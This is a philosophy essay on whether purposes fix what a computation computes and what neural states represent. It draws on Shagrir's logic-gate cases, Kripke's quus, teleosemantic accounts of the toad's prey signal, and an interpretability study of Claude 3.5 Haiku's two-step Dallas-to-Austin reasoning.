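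On Shagrir's view, a change of content changes the computation only when it changes which physical states are grouped together. Suppose a neuron fires below 5 millivolts for green things and above 5 for red things. That is a reason to put the cutoff at 5. If the same voltage ranges corresponded to round and rectangular things instead, the cutoff would still be at 5 and the computation would be the same.

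Shagrir denies that the task is just whatever the theorist wants to explain. Theorists can choose whether to study how the visual system extracts depth, but their choice doesn't affect whether it does so, any more than it affects whether the visual system digests food.

Shagrir gives the task an important role, but this offers little support for the idea that goals produce content. He uses content to determine which function a system computes, so he can't also use that function to explain where the content comes from. He says his argument is meant to work with any familiar theory of content.

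The elimination is also less convincing for the saw with the simple motor. There, the fact that the motor starts at 5 volts seems to settle that the cutoff is at 5 volts. This fact is about what the output does, and we can state it without mentioning hands. The saw with two speeds fits Shagrir's argument better, because its later mechanism is compatible with both readings.

### Purposes without content

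Gualtiero Piccinini agrees that facts outside the gate can matter, but doesn't think they need to be facts about content. *Computation without Representation* (Piccinini 2008) individuates computational states by their functional properties, which a mechanistic explanation can specify without saying what the states represent. For the saw with the simple motor, the explanation would be that the gate's job is to feed a motor that starts at 5 volts.

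Piccinini ties functions to goals. In a passage that Shagrir quotes, he defines a function of this kind as a stable contribution that a trait or artefact of organisms makes to one of their goals. The goal can be survival or something that a person wants. He doesn't require a history of selection, because he thinks a visual system could compute even if its computation had no history.

Shagrir objects that this account doesn't explain how an organism's goals pick out one mathematical function. The visual system helps an animal survive by detecting the edges of objects. According to some theories, it does this by calculating how quickly the change in light intensity itself changes across the image. Shagrir asks why the system's function should be this calculation rather than edge detection, a function we describe in terms of content.

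The two-speed motor raises a separate problem, because the next part of the mechanism doesn't determine whether the circuit computes AND or OR. In *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2025) argue that Piccinini's strategy can't deal adequately with Shagrir's device. They appeal to functions that extend further into the world, and hold that these needn't involve content. For the saw, that could mean looking past the motor to the tile. We can say whether the saw is for cutting or polishing without saying that its voltages represent anything.

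Dimitri Coelho Mollo also gives purposes a role in computation. In *Why go for a computation-based approach to cognitive representation*, he says that a computing system is a mechanism whose function, due to selection or design, is to compute. Two physically identical systems can therefore differ in whether they have this function. He wants to explain representation partly through computation, which reverses Shagrir's order of explanation. On one version of this approach, which he finds promising, purposes help determine what a system computes but not what its states represent.

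This view has the advantage of explaining errors. Suppose the gate in the saw with the simple motor wears out and gives 6 volts when only one hand is on. The motor starts and the tiler loses a fingertip. If the gate's function is to compute AND, it has *miscomputed*. Without a function to compare it with, we could say only that the worn gate's output voltages have changed, not that they are wrong.

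### Neither AND nor OR

Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation Without Representation*, thinks that the table of voltages already specifies what the device computes. The device has three kinds of input and three kinds of output, and a definite rule connects them. AND and OR appear only when someone merges two of the three kinds. He grants that context can determine which logical operation we find interesting, but denies that it changes the computation. According to Dewhurst, Piccinini concedes more to Shagrir by accepting that the device carries out several computations and that context determines which is most explanatory.

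Dewhurst starts with a simpler gate, whose output is 5 volts if both inputs are 5 volts and 0 volts otherwise. It computes AND if 5 volts counts as 1, and OR if 0 volts counts as 1, so we can't say which it computes until we choose what counts as 1. But we can tell it apart from its mirror image, a gate whose output is 0 volts only if both inputs are 0 volts, by the voltages alone, and Dewhurst thinks this is enough.

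This would make Shagrir's example fit the role claim, because the saw's gate would perform the same computation for cutters and polishers, even though they use it for different purposes. But Dewhurst says we are free to assign whatever content we like after we have identified the computation, and he doesn't offer a theory of content. So on his view, a purpose could still select the content of the 3 volts, even if it can't select the function.

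A drawback of Dewhurst's view is that some machines that seem to compute the same thing don't. An adder with three voltage ranges and an adder with two both add, but he has to say that they perform different computations. He accepts this and says that they share only an algorithm. He also admits that, since no two physical systems are exactly alike, his argument might imply that no two ever compute the same thing. He calls this a serious issue and isn't sure how to answer it. One option is to let experts say which differences matter, such as those in voltage but not temperature.

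Shagrir argues in *In Defense of the Semantic View of Computation* (2018) that always choosing the more basic structure might undermine the idea of computational equivalence. This is the problem of Mary and Paul again. It gives a science of vision good reason to group voltages together, but perhaps no reason to think that the brain computes only what the science describes.

### Egan's reply to Shagrir

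Egan regards the mathematical function as essential to a mechanism. She calls cognitive content, such as tiles or minutes, a *gloss* that helps people see how the mathematics explains a capacity such as sight. Explainers can't choose just any gloss. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan says that we may interpret a system's states as prices on the Dow Jones index only if those states track the market.

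In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, a comment on Egan's 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation*, Shagrir argues that she can't separate the mathematics from the gloss. He imagines an arm with pressure sensors on the left and right of its grasping surface. Both sensors feed a gate that outputs a high voltage if either input is high. In the first scenario, the sensors give a high voltage under pressure and a high output moves the arm, so the arm moves if there is pressure on either side. We explain this by saying that the gate computes OR. In the second, the sensors give a low voltage under pressure and a low output moves the arm, so the arm moves only if there is pressure on both sides. We explain this by saying that the same gate computes AND.

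Shagrir thinks what the voltages represent determines whether the circuit computes AND or OR. If he is right, and what they represent is only a gloss, then the mathematical function is partly a gloss too. That would be awkward for Egan, who thinks the computational structure is real.

Egan answers in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the differences between the two scenarios are causal. The gate receives different voltages, and how it responds to them depends on its internal organisation. She thinks a description of how the gate behaves at each voltage leaves nothing for content to determine.

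Egan's reply works well for the arm, because the wiring differs between the scenarios and we can describe wiring without mentioning content. But Dewhurst already offers a full list of what the gate does at each voltage, and that list doesn't include the words AND and OR. If Egan offers only such a list, it is hard to see why one mathematical function rather than the other should be essential to the gate. If she adds the wiring, she has to look outside the gate, as Piccinini does. The saw with two speeds is harder for her, because its wiring is the same for cutting and polishing.

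The debate continues. Shagrir's comment lists his forthcoming book with Jack Copeland, *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, and a forthcoming paper by Klein subtitled "Isomorphism, Not Indeterminacy". He counts Klein, Dewhurst, Coelho Mollo and Piccinini's later work among those who leave the assignment of 0s and 1s out of computational theory. He points out that leaving it out doesn't settle which voltages to group together.

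| | What settles the computation | Role of purposes | Is the account mechanistic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shagrir | Content relevant to the task | The task determines which pattern counts | Yes, if content itself has a mechanistic explanation |
| Piccinini | The gate's function in a wider mechanism | Functions contribute to organisms' goals | Yes |
| Dewhurst | The physical description | None | Yes |
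| Coelho Mollo | Functional role | Design or selection supplies the function | Yes |
| Egan | Causal organisation, described mathematically | The explainer's purposes affect only the gloss | Yes, apart from the gloss |

None of these views treats a purpose as a cause of the output. Coelho Mollo distinguishes what makes something a certain kind of computation from what makes it run, and says that only physical properties make it run. Similarly, a coin is worth a pound because of what a government has decided, but it works in a vending machine because of its size and weight. An account can therefore be mechanistic even if a purpose helps determine what a step counts as.

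### What fixes the task

Anyone who says that a gate computes AND because of its task has to explain what gives it that task. For the saw, the obvious answer is that the manufacturer intended it for cutting. But we then have to explain what makes that intention about cutting, just as we have to explain what makes the tiler's intention about counting tiles. Appealing to a further intention would raise the same question again.

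Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) shows how hard this question is. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, *quus*:

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

If you meant quus, you should have answered 5. All your earlier answers fit both functions, so they can't show which you meant. The sceptic can also reinterpret the method you say you were following. If you say you counted out two heaps of marbles, pushed them together and counted the result, the sceptic can reply that by "count" you meant ordinary counting unless one of the heaps had 57 marbles or more.

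Wanting to add doesn't settle what "plus" means either, because the sceptic will ask what makes that a desire to add rather than to "quadd". So a goal can't explain the meaning of "plus" if the goal's own content is open to the same doubt.

Shagrir's problem is which voltages to group together when we already know what the gate would do for every pair of inputs, whereas Kripke's is which rule "plus" follows in cases that haven't come up, even though we agree on how to read the numerals. A real adding machine has both problems. Egan points out that addition covers infinitely many numbers, so describing a device as an adder idealises it somewhat. Shagrir's pair of gates can take only 0 and 1 as inputs, and plus and quus agree on those.

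The same question arises for a single step in a sum. In 68 + 57, you add 8 and 7 to get 15, write 5 and carry 1. The carried 1 stands for ten only because the addition is in base ten. Suppose a tiler writes the same four digits in the same places to add 6 feet 8 inches and 5 feet 7 inches. He also gets 15 and carries 1, but his 1 stands for one foot, or twelve inches, so he writes 3 rather than 5 and ends with 12 feet 3 inches.

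If each person carries the 1 before writing anything else, their work is the same up to that point. The carried 1 stands for a ten in one sum and a foot in the other, because it joins a 6 that already stood for six tens or six feet. This difference doesn't come from their goals, even though one person wants a number and the other wants a length. The tiler's 1 stands for a foot whether he wants the total to order edging strip or to win an argument.

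The function of the whole procedure doesn't fix what the 1 means either. Imagine a person who computes quus by adding in columns as usual, then replacing the answer with 5 if either number was 57 or more. Given 68 and 57, she carries a 1, gets 125, crosses it out and writes 5. Her carried 1 stands for one ten, just as yours does. Her whole procedure computes quus, but one of its stages is ordinary addition. A sceptic could ask what makes that stage ordinary addition, but we wouldn't answer by saying that she is computing quus.

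### Ways to stop the regress

Kripke argues that a person's *dispositions*, that is, what they would answer if asked, don't explain why they mean plus rather than quus, even though most people would answer 125 to 68 + 57. Some numbers are too long for anyone to take in, so we have no dispositions to add them, though they still have a sum. People are also disposed to make mistakes. If meaning followed dispositions, someone who regularly forgot to carry in certain sums would be correctly computing some other function. Dispositions also only let us predict what a person will answer, and don't establish what they should answer.

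Dispositions help even less in deciding whether Shagrir's gate computes AND or OR. Its table of voltages lists everything it is disposed to do, and the table fits both functions. The motor's dispositions can settle the question if the motor simply starts at 5 volts, but not if it has two speeds.

An interpreter's choice could stop the regress for artefacts. A tiler who buys the saw for polishing can decide that slow turning counts as running, and nothing about the saw makes him wrong. Egan treats cognitive content in roughly this way. But the interpreter's decision has content too, so the regress would continue. Relying on an interpreter would also make the task depend on observers, which Shagrir rejects.

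Kripke's proposal, drawn from Wittgenstein, appeals to *a community's practice*. He accepts that no fact about one person, considered alone, makes it true that they mean plus. But other people are entitled to say that a child means plus once the child's answers agree with theirs often enough. This is a good description of how children learn to carry. A teacher who sees 68 + 57 = 115 says that the child forgot to carry the 1, not that the child has mastered another function.

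However, a community has only done finitely many sums, so its past answers also fit some function like quus with a larger number in place of 57. Kripke's proposal concerns when we may say that someone means plus, so it doesn't supply the missing fact. He doesn't claim that the community's agreement makes 125 the right answer. The proposal also seems unsuited to the visual system, since nobody teaches neurons to detect edges or corrects them when they get it wrong.

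The last option is *a goal that needs no representation*. Piccinini's appeal to survival is an example. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that all organisms, even bacteria, have goals of their own because they constantly produce and maintain themselves. A bacterium that swims towards food doesn't need to think about food or intend to reach it. If Jaeger is right, the bacterium's goal is not a thought, so we don't have to ask what it is about. But he believes that the goals of algorithms always come from outside, so on his view the purpose of the saw's circuit comes from the people who make and use it.

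This stops the regress, but every working part of an animal serves the goal of staying alive, so that goal can't by itself explain why one part computes AND and another OR. It doesn't separate plus from quus either, since an animal that never meets 57 of anything will do equally well with both. To get a definite function, we need to know what a particular part contributes to survival, and one way to find out is to ask which of its effects natural selection favoured.

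## The toad's prey signal: goals that come from selection

When a beetle walks past a hungry toad, the toad turns towards it and snaps it up with its tongue. The goal of snapping is to get food, though the toad doesn't need to know this. Toads that snapped at prey were better fed and left more descendants, so today's toads inherit the brain mechanisms that made their ancestors snap. Teleosemantic theories use goals of this kind to explain how states of an animal's brain can be about something.

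### From the eye to the tongue

In *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*, Ewert describes experiments on common toads that he and his colleagues began in the early 1960s. They moved black shapes around a toad at a constant speed, against a white background, and counted how often it turned towards them. Toads treated a stripe as prey when it moved lengthwise, which the researchers called a "worm", but not when it moved broadside on, which they called an "anti-worm". A horizontal stripe is a worm if it moves sideways and an anti-worm if it moves up or down, so toads respond to how an object's shape relates to its movement, not to the shape alone.

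Visual signals reach the tongue in roughly four stages.

1. *Ganglion cells* in the retina, whose fibres form the optic nerve, respond to moving objects. In a freely moving toad, their response depends on an object's visual angle, which is how much of the field of view it takes up.
2. The retina sends signals in parallel to the *optic tectum*, a region of the midbrain, and to the *pretectal thalamus*. Some pretectal cells respond best to large objects, or to objects that extend across their direction of movement. The pretectal thalamus inhibits the tectum.
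3. *Prey-selective cells* in the tectum combine excitation from within the tectum with this inhibition. They fire strongly at worms and hardly at all at anti-worms.
4. These cells send fibres to the motor neurons that control the jaw and tongue.

Ewert's group recorded from prey-selective cells while toads moved about. When a worm passed at the side, a cell's firing rose steeply, and shortly afterwards the toad turned towards it. When the worm was in front, a cell fired briskly and fell silent as the toad snapped. Electrical stimulation near these cells makes a toad turn or snap even when no prey is present. After damage to the pretectal thalamus, the toad responds to every moving object as prey. So the cells seem to help cause the snap, although Ewert thinks it probably takes a small population of them, not a single cell.

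It is less clear what their firing represents. It might mean "A small, dark thing is moving there", "There is food there" or "Snap there". Suppose a researcher pulls a strip of black card past the toad. The firing is accurate if it means that a small, dark thing is moving, but false if it means that there is food. If it means "Snap there", it is an instruction, which the toad carries out without getting a meal.

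### Three theories of its content

Ruth Millikan starts with a signal's *consumer*, her term for the system that uses the signal. Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, explains this approach with the honeybee's dance. Bees that watch a dance in the hive fly to a place that depends on the dance's pattern. In the past, flying there helped the hive survive when there was nectar there. So the dance has the indicative content that there is nectar there, and the imperative content "Fly there". The same reasoning applies to the toad's prey-selective cells.

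1. Their consumer is the motor system that moves the jaw and tongue.
2. Toads still have this system because it got food into their ancestors.
3. It did so only when there was food where the ancestor snapped.
4. So the firing means that there is food at that place. It also has the imperative content "Snap there".

Karen Neander starts with the system that produces the signal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her view using the frog, which snaps at prey much as the toad does.

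1. A visual system can have the function of entering a certain state when certain things act on it.
2. Natural selection can favour a system only for sensitivities that it has.
3. A frog's visual system is sensitive to an object's size, darkness and movement, but not to its nutritional value.
4. So the signal represents something small, dark and moving.

For Ewert's toads, the equivalent would be a small thing moving lengthwise. Neander agrees that selection favoured this response because such things were often nutritious, but she treats the nutrition as evolutionary background, not as part of the content.

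A worm affects the toad's brain only through light and an image on the retina, so Neander also has to explain why the signal isn't about those. She answers that selection favoured responding to the light because doing so was a means of responding to the worm. The reverse isn't true, since toads don't respond to light by first responding to worms.

One of Ewert's results supports a content of this more distant kind. In freely moving toads, retinal cells follow an object's visual angle, whereas tectal cells follow its actual size. A small square nearby and a large one farther off can have the same visual angle, so tectal cells that respond differently to them are tracking the object, not just its image. Peter Schulte has extended Neander's theory by giving such *perceptual constancies* a central role, according to the abstract of an article by Lance Balthazar on PhilArchive. The toad's constancy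 has limits, however, since in earlier work on toads immobilised with drugs, tectal cells followed visual angle, like retinal cells.

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Nicholas Shea (2018) starts with the task and combines task functions with the relations that an internal state has to the world. Rupert's (2021) commentary of the same title gives a summary from which we can extract three steps.

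1. Find the system's task function. Toads catch prey that moves in many directions and patterns, and selection has stabilised this ability.
2. Find the correlations and structural correspondences between the system's internal states and the world. A structural correspondence is a match between relations, like the match between distances on a map and distances on the ground.
3. The content of a state is the correlation or correspondence that directly explains how the system came to perform its task successfully.

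On Shea's theory, the toad's signal probably means "There is prey there". Snapping when the cells fire feeds the toad because their firing correlates with prey, while the correlation with lengthwise movement explains how the brain picks prey out. But one could argue that the correlation with lengthwise movement is more direct, so it isn't certain that Shea's theory agrees with Millikan's here.

The theories agree more about the retinal cells. These cells send signals to both the tectum, which helps the toad catch prey, and the pretectal thalamus, which helps it avoid threats. These consumers therefore don't need food to be present whenever a retinal cell fires. On Shea's theory, a retinal cell's weak correlation with prey helps explain the toad's success only through the tectum's use of it. The theories assign roughly the following contents.

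| | Retinal ganglion cell | Prey-selective tectal cells |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Something is moving there | There is food there; snap there |
| Neander | Something of a certain visual angle is moving there | A small thing is moving lengthwise there |
| Shea | Something of a certain visual angle is moving there | There is prey there; snap there |

Ewert's name for the tectal cells, "prey-detectors", fits Neander's answer as well as it fits Millikan's, because Ewert defines prey by the shapes and movements that make toads snap.

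A thought experiment by Paul Pietroski makes Millikan's answer look less natural. He imagines colour-blind creatures, the kimu, in which a mutation makes red trigger a brain state they enjoy. They therefore climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise, which keeps them away from predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory the state means that there are fewer predators in that direction, even though a kimu would join a crowd of predators around a red flag. Millikan accepts this result and replies that the properties an animal represents need not be those that cause its representations, since otherwise a tortoise could never represent something as food. Pietroski's case seems stronger against her account of what the kimu see than against her account of what the state is for.

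### Toads with the same brains and different goals

To apply the test, we need two groups of toads with the same brains and surroundings but different goals. Suppose both live among nourishing worms that eat toads' eggs. In one group, food used to be scarce, and snapping at worms spread because it fed the toads. In the other, food was always plentiful, and snapping spread because it protected the eggs.

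On Millikan's theory, the same firing means "There is food there" in the first group and "There is an egg-eater there" in the second. Shea's theory probably gives the same result, because a different correlation explains why the behaviour became established in each group. Both correlations exist in both groups, and the history of selection determines which one gives the firing its content (the selection claim). On Neander's theory, the firing represents a small thing moving lengthwise in both groups, because selection favoured the same sensitivity in each. The benefit of snapping then affects only what the signal is for, though the signal's content still depends on selection having favoured that sensitivity.

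None of these theories supports the strong claim. The retinal cells and the prey-selective cells both help the toad to feed, yet they differ in content on all three theories. To explain the difference, we have to mention what each cell correlates with, where it comes in the pathway and what later stages do with its output. A goal also can't make up for a missing correlation. Knowing whether a beetle will walk past tomorrow might help toads to feed, but that doesn't make any cell represent it.

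The toad's current goals have less effect on what its prey signal means than its history does. Ewert reports that when a toad is ignoring prey, a prey-selective cell fires only weakly at a worm, but still responds more to a worm than to an anti-worm. In the mating season, toads attend mainly to mates, and it takes more to make them snap. These changes seem to affect how strongly the toad responds and what it does next, without turning a prey signal into a mate signal. This fits the role claim, although the weaker firing means the step itself isn't quite the same.

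Shea describes an imaginary device in which the content of an intermediate step does change with the task. Suppose one part of a screen shows two shapes with a total area of 12 square centimetres, and another part shows three shapes with a total area of 18. The device cuts each of the two shapes into three pieces and each of the three shapes into two, giving two intermediate patterns of six pieces each. It then merges each piece in one pattern with a piece in the other, leaving six shapes with a total area of 30.

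If a teacher uses the device to teach multiplication, both intermediate patterns represent 6, the product of two and three. If a printer uses it to work out how much ink the original shapes need, one pattern represents an area of 12 and the other an area of 18. The mechanism is the same in both cases, but a different property of each pattern carries the content, since the teacher needs the number of pieces and the printer needs their area. So the task also helps to determine what counts as the vehicle, much as it helps to determine how the voltages in Shagrir's gate are grouped. Here too the choice is limited, because wanting to subtract would not make the device subtract.

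### Whether inner stages represent the outside world

The philosopher Rosa Cao, who works within teleosemantics, doubts that a single neuron receives any message about the outside world. She argues that a receiver gets meaningful information from a signal only if it can use the signal to obtain rewards from its environment and has some flexibility in how it responds. A motor neuron in a toad's brainstem receives only local inputs, mainly chemicals that other cells release, and its output affects only other cells. Cao concludes that signals between single neurons are at best weakly meaningful, even if they correlate closely with events outside the animal. On her view, representing the world requires a receiver at the level of the whole organism.

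This argument is stronger for the early stages of the pathway than for the last. The whole toad can get a worm by snapping, so we could treat it, or at least its entire feeding system, as the consumer of the prey signal. The tectum is a less convincing receiver for the retina's signals, because it takes in and sends out nothing but signals. Millikan could reply that a consumer's function depends on what it contributed to the survival of past toads, not on what it gets for itself. Shea's theory is about how a state helps the whole system perform its task, so it doesn't seem to need a separately rewarded receiver for each stage.

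If Cao is right, a process can serve a goal even if its intermediate steps don't represent anything in the outside world. The retinal cells' activity would correlate with moving objects, and the toad would use it to catch prey, but only the signal to the whole animal would represent the prey.

### Fodor's objection and the hoverfly's rule

Jerry Fodor objected that natural selection can't settle what a signal means. Suppose that in a frog's habitat all flies are small, dark and moving, and nothing else is. Snapping at flies is then exactly as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things. So Fodor argued that we can describe the function of the frog's detector as detecting either one, and that the content of its signal remains indeterminate.

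The usual reply is that selection favours a trait *for* the effects that caused it to spread. A heart's pumping and thumping always occur together, but only the pumping helped hearts to spread. This test removes some candidates, but not all. Neander gives the example of a gene that alters an antelope's haemoglobin so that its blood takes up more oxygen, which lets it live on higher ground, where the pasture is better. Each of these effects helped the gene to spread. Similarly, the frog's detector spread because it responded to small, dark, moving things and because this response fed the frog.

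Each theory therefore needs a rule for picking one link in the chain. Neander picks what the visual system is sensitive to, and Millikan picks what the consumer needed to succeed. Critics of Millikan object that success depended on too many things. A frog did badly if its fly was infected or a crow was nearby, so perhaps the signal means "uninfected food, with no crow about". Millikan can exclude permanent background conditions, such as gravity, because they don't vary with the signal. She has more trouble excluding infections and crows, which come and go. Neander avoids the problem because frogs' eyes can't detect infections in flies.

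David Papineau argues that content is indeterminate in creatures whose minds don't divide into beliefs and desires, and Daniel Dennett sees no problem with this indeterminacy. This seems reasonable for the toad, since nothing in its behaviour requires us to choose between "food" and "small thing moving lengthwise". Shea suggests relying less on intuitions about such cases and more on the contents that successful scientific explanations need.

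Millikan also uses selection to say which rule an animal is following, in answer to Kripke's problem about "plus" and "quus". Her example is the male hoverfly, which chases passing females. He turns towards a point where he can intercept the female, and the size of his turn depends on where her image falls on his retina and how fast it is moving. Suppose that no male has ever met a female whose image moved at one particular speed. Then the past turns fit both the normal rule and a deviant rule on which males stay still at that speed.

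Millikan argues that these rules don't explain past catches equally well. Earlier males caught females because their turns took them to the point of interception, and the normal rule describes how a turn does this. The clause about staying still played no part in any catch. So today's males have the function of following the normal rule, even at the speed that has never come up. A male that turns the wrong way because of a damaged eye is breaking this rule rather than following a different one. The appeal to dispositions couldn't explain that difference.

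This is a better answer for hoverflies than an appeal to survival alone, because it refers to how the turns produced the catches. But it depends on there being a fact about which explanation is right. A sceptic could ask why the explanation shouldn't mention the deviant rule, and Millikan has to reply that an explanation leaves out whatever made no difference. Evolution also didn't select people for adding large numbers. Millikan extends the answer to such abilities through learning mechanisms, whose functions can give functions to the new things they produce. That extension is harder to check than the hoverfly case.

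### Swampman

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and by pure chance produces an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks and talks as Davidson does, and Davidson's friends can't tell the difference. But neither selection nor learning produced Swampman's brain, so if content depends on history, his brain states aren't about anything.

A swamp toad raises the same problem. When a worm passes, its tectal cells fire and it snaps, as an ordinary toad would. The firing correlates with food, lengthwise movement and patterns of light, but the swamp toad has no selection history to determine which of these is the content. We should expect this if the selection claim is right, since the mechanism and its surroundings leave several contents open. Most people still want to say that Swampman, at least, has thoughts.

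Fred Dretske replied that things that look designed can mislead us. He imagined a storm in a junkyard that assembles a copy of his old car, except that the needle of its fuel gauge doesn't move with the level in the tank. Nobody designed the gauge to measure fuel, so it isn't failing to do anything, even though we might call it broken. Another reply is that teleosemantics is a theory of what content really is, as chemistry is of what water is, and that intuitions about imaginary cases can't refute it. This reply is weaker for conscious experience. If Swampman has a sensation of red because his brain is like Davidson's, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and that looks like content.

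Shea makes a concession that weakens the objection. As Landau and Keren explain in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), he accepts that Swampman has no settled content at first. But Swampman then gets feedback from his surroundings, and once learning has stabilised some of his successful behaviour, his internal states can acquire content. The same reasoning allows Shea's theory to cover trained neural networks. Rupert notes that, for Shea, contributing to a system's survival can also stabilise a function. So a swamp toad that stays alive by eating worms could acquire a prey signal without learning anything. It is odd that the signal should gain content after some unspecified number of meals, but many other things, such as habits, also begin gradually.

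One could instead ignore a mechanism's history and base content on what the mechanism is disposed to do now. Hundertmark (2023) warns in *The dilemma of ahistorical teleosemantics* that content may then depend too heavily on current circumstances.

Rupert objects to Shea on different grounds, denying that cognitive science mainly explains success. For example, people who have seen the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it are more likely to write "lamp" when asked to list pieces of furniture. Psychologists might well explain this by representations of the words, but writing "lamp" is neither a success nor a failure. Shea could reply that these representations get their content from other tasks, such as reading. Rupert considers a reply of this kind and doubts it works, because Shea counts two states as the same representation only if the system processes them in the same way. If Rupert is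 right, some steps have content even though their own process has no goal.

### How a history can matter to a present snap

If a signal's content depends on its history, that content seems unable to cause the toad's tongue to move. The swamp toad snaps exactly as an ordinary toad does despite its different history, so only the present firing and connections seem to matter to the movement.

The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience* denies that the physical details of neural activity alone determine its effects. It argues that many slightly different patterns have the same effect because later neurons respond to them alike, so the effects depend on what the patterns mean for those neurons. The article may be right about which groups of patterns matter. But its argument doesn't support a theory on which meaning depends on history, since the later neurons in a swamp toad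 also respond alike to these patterns.

Shea accepts that mentioning content doesn't change the causal account of what happens inside the animal. He thinks we mention content to explain how the animal deals with its environment. A description of cells and muscles can explain why the tongue moves, but not why moving it feeds the toad, because the description leaves out prey. This seems right and is compatible with a mechanistic account, but accepting it means giving up the idea that content makes anything happen.

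Dretske tries to keep more of that idea by distinguishing two kinds of cause. A *triggering cause* starts a process on a particular occasion, while a *structuring cause* explains why that trigger has that effect. When someone presses a switch and a light comes on, the press is the triggering cause. The electrician's work is the structuring cause, because it explains why the switch turns on the light and not the fan. Dretske argues that a state's content can be a structuring cause.

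1. An internal state indicates that some condition holds, such as the presence of food.
2. An animal gets a reward when it makes a certain movement in that condition.
3. Because the state indicates the condition, learning connects the state to the movement.
4. So the fact that the state indicates the condition helps to explain why the state now causes the movement.

The history that fixes a state's content can be over by the time the state triggers a movement, just as an electrician doesn't have to be in the room when the light comes on.

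The third step refers to learning in an individual animal, and Dretske kept this restriction for contents that explain behaviour. He argued that natural selection explains why there are toads with certain connections, but not why a particular toad has them, which is due to its genes and development. Ewert found that toads distinguish worms from anti-worms after metamorphosis, without any experience of catching prey. So by Dretske's standard the prey signal may have a content, but this content doesn't explain why an inexperienced toad snaps. People who think selection explains the features of individual animals can reject the restriction.

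Hand-fed toads meet Dretske's standard better. They learn to associate the hand with food, and their normal preference for worm-like objects weakens, so they also try to catch other moving things. Past links between the hand and food help to explain why such a toad now responds as it does. Ewert also reports that when researchers inactivate a part of the forebrain involved in this learning, the toads lose what they learned and go back to preferring worm-like objects. Their history of being fed by hand no longer affects their behaviour, because it did so only through the changes it had left in the brain.

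## A language model's steps between Dallas and Austin

Training shapes the internal states of a language model, much as natural selection shaped the toad's prey signal. A *language model* is a neural network that takes in text and calculates how likely each word is to come next. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes two stages of training. Developers first train the network on an enormous amount of text, adjusting the strengths of its connections so that it gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. They then train it on examples of good answers and on people's rankings of its responses, so that it follows instructions instead of continuing them. The finished model writes by choosing a likely word, adding it to the text and repeating.

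The network turns each word into a long list of numbers, which successive layers update using information from earlier words. Nobody gives these numbers a meaning beforehand, so researchers have to work out what they stand for, as with the voltages in Shagrir's gate.

### Finding features and altering them

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in October 2024. Single units in the model's neural network are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate part of the first. The second network has 30 million replacement units, called *features*, and only a few are active at a time. The method had four main steps.

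1. Run a piece of text through the imitation and record which features are active. Label each feature by looking at other texts that activate it.
2. Trace how strongly the features promote or suppress one another and the model's answer. Discard those that contribute little.
3. Group features with related meanings by hand.
4. Go back to the original model, strengthen or suppress a group, and see whether the answer changes as expected.

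The fourth step matters most, because the imitation is imperfect and could reach the same answer in a different way.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Researchers found an intermediate step, which the model would not need if it had memorised a similar sentence. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate others that promote naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features together lead to "Austin".

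Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features they had found using a similar sentence about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. Some of their other swaps, in which the new features weren't for a US state, needed a stronger intervention.

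The step through Texas isn't the only route. The Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly, so a shortcut operates alongside the two-step reasoning.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the texts they tried, and that they chose to report successes. Even in these cases, they think they found only a small fraction of the mechanism. The method also doesn't explain how the model decides which earlier words to draw on. So the experiment shows that a model can take an intermediate step of this kind, but not how often it does so.

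### Where a goal might enter unnoticed

The researchers call certain features "Texas" because of what activates them and what they cause. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) says most theories of content rely on one or both of these. *Information* principles tie a state's content to what the state correlates with, and *use* principles tie it to what the state leads the system to do; neither kind seems to involve a goal.

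A researcher's goal affects which features get described, but not what those features respond to. Millière and Buckner explain that researchers start with a network's behaviour on some task and look for the parts responsible for it. Someone who wanted to know how Claude recognises English would have kept different features from the same sentence.

The labels are a harder case. One feature in the Texas group responds to text about law and government in Texas. Its connection with law hardly matters for finding the capital, though it might matter a great deal for a question about Texan courts. Lindsey and colleagues think such a feature can keep the same meaning while different parts of that meaning become relevant. The feature responds to the same kinds of text whatever the question is, so this seems a better description than saying that the task selects part of the feature's content, as the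 purpose of the saw seemed to select between AND and OR.

When the researchers changed the model's task by suppressing the features for "capital", the features that promote naming a capital weakened, but the Texas features stayed largely the same. Programmers built a separation like this into the General Problem Solver. In this example, Claude seems to have learned one without anyone building it in.

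Goals still have a role, because a representation has to be capable of being wrong. Suppose a confusing sentence about Oakland activates the Texas features. To call this a mistake, we need to know what the features are *supposed* to respond to. Millière and Buckner argue that we can't determine this just from what a state correlates with and what it causes. We also need a theory of the state's function, which usually appeals to a history of selection or learning.

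In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) think training can supply such a function, as Shea's theory also allows. On their view, the function of a pattern of connections is whatever it did that helped reduce the model's errors in training.

But predicting the next word is nearly as general a goal as believing the truth, so it can't explain why some features are about Texas and others about California. That goal might matter more to whether the Texas features are about the state or only about text that mentions it.

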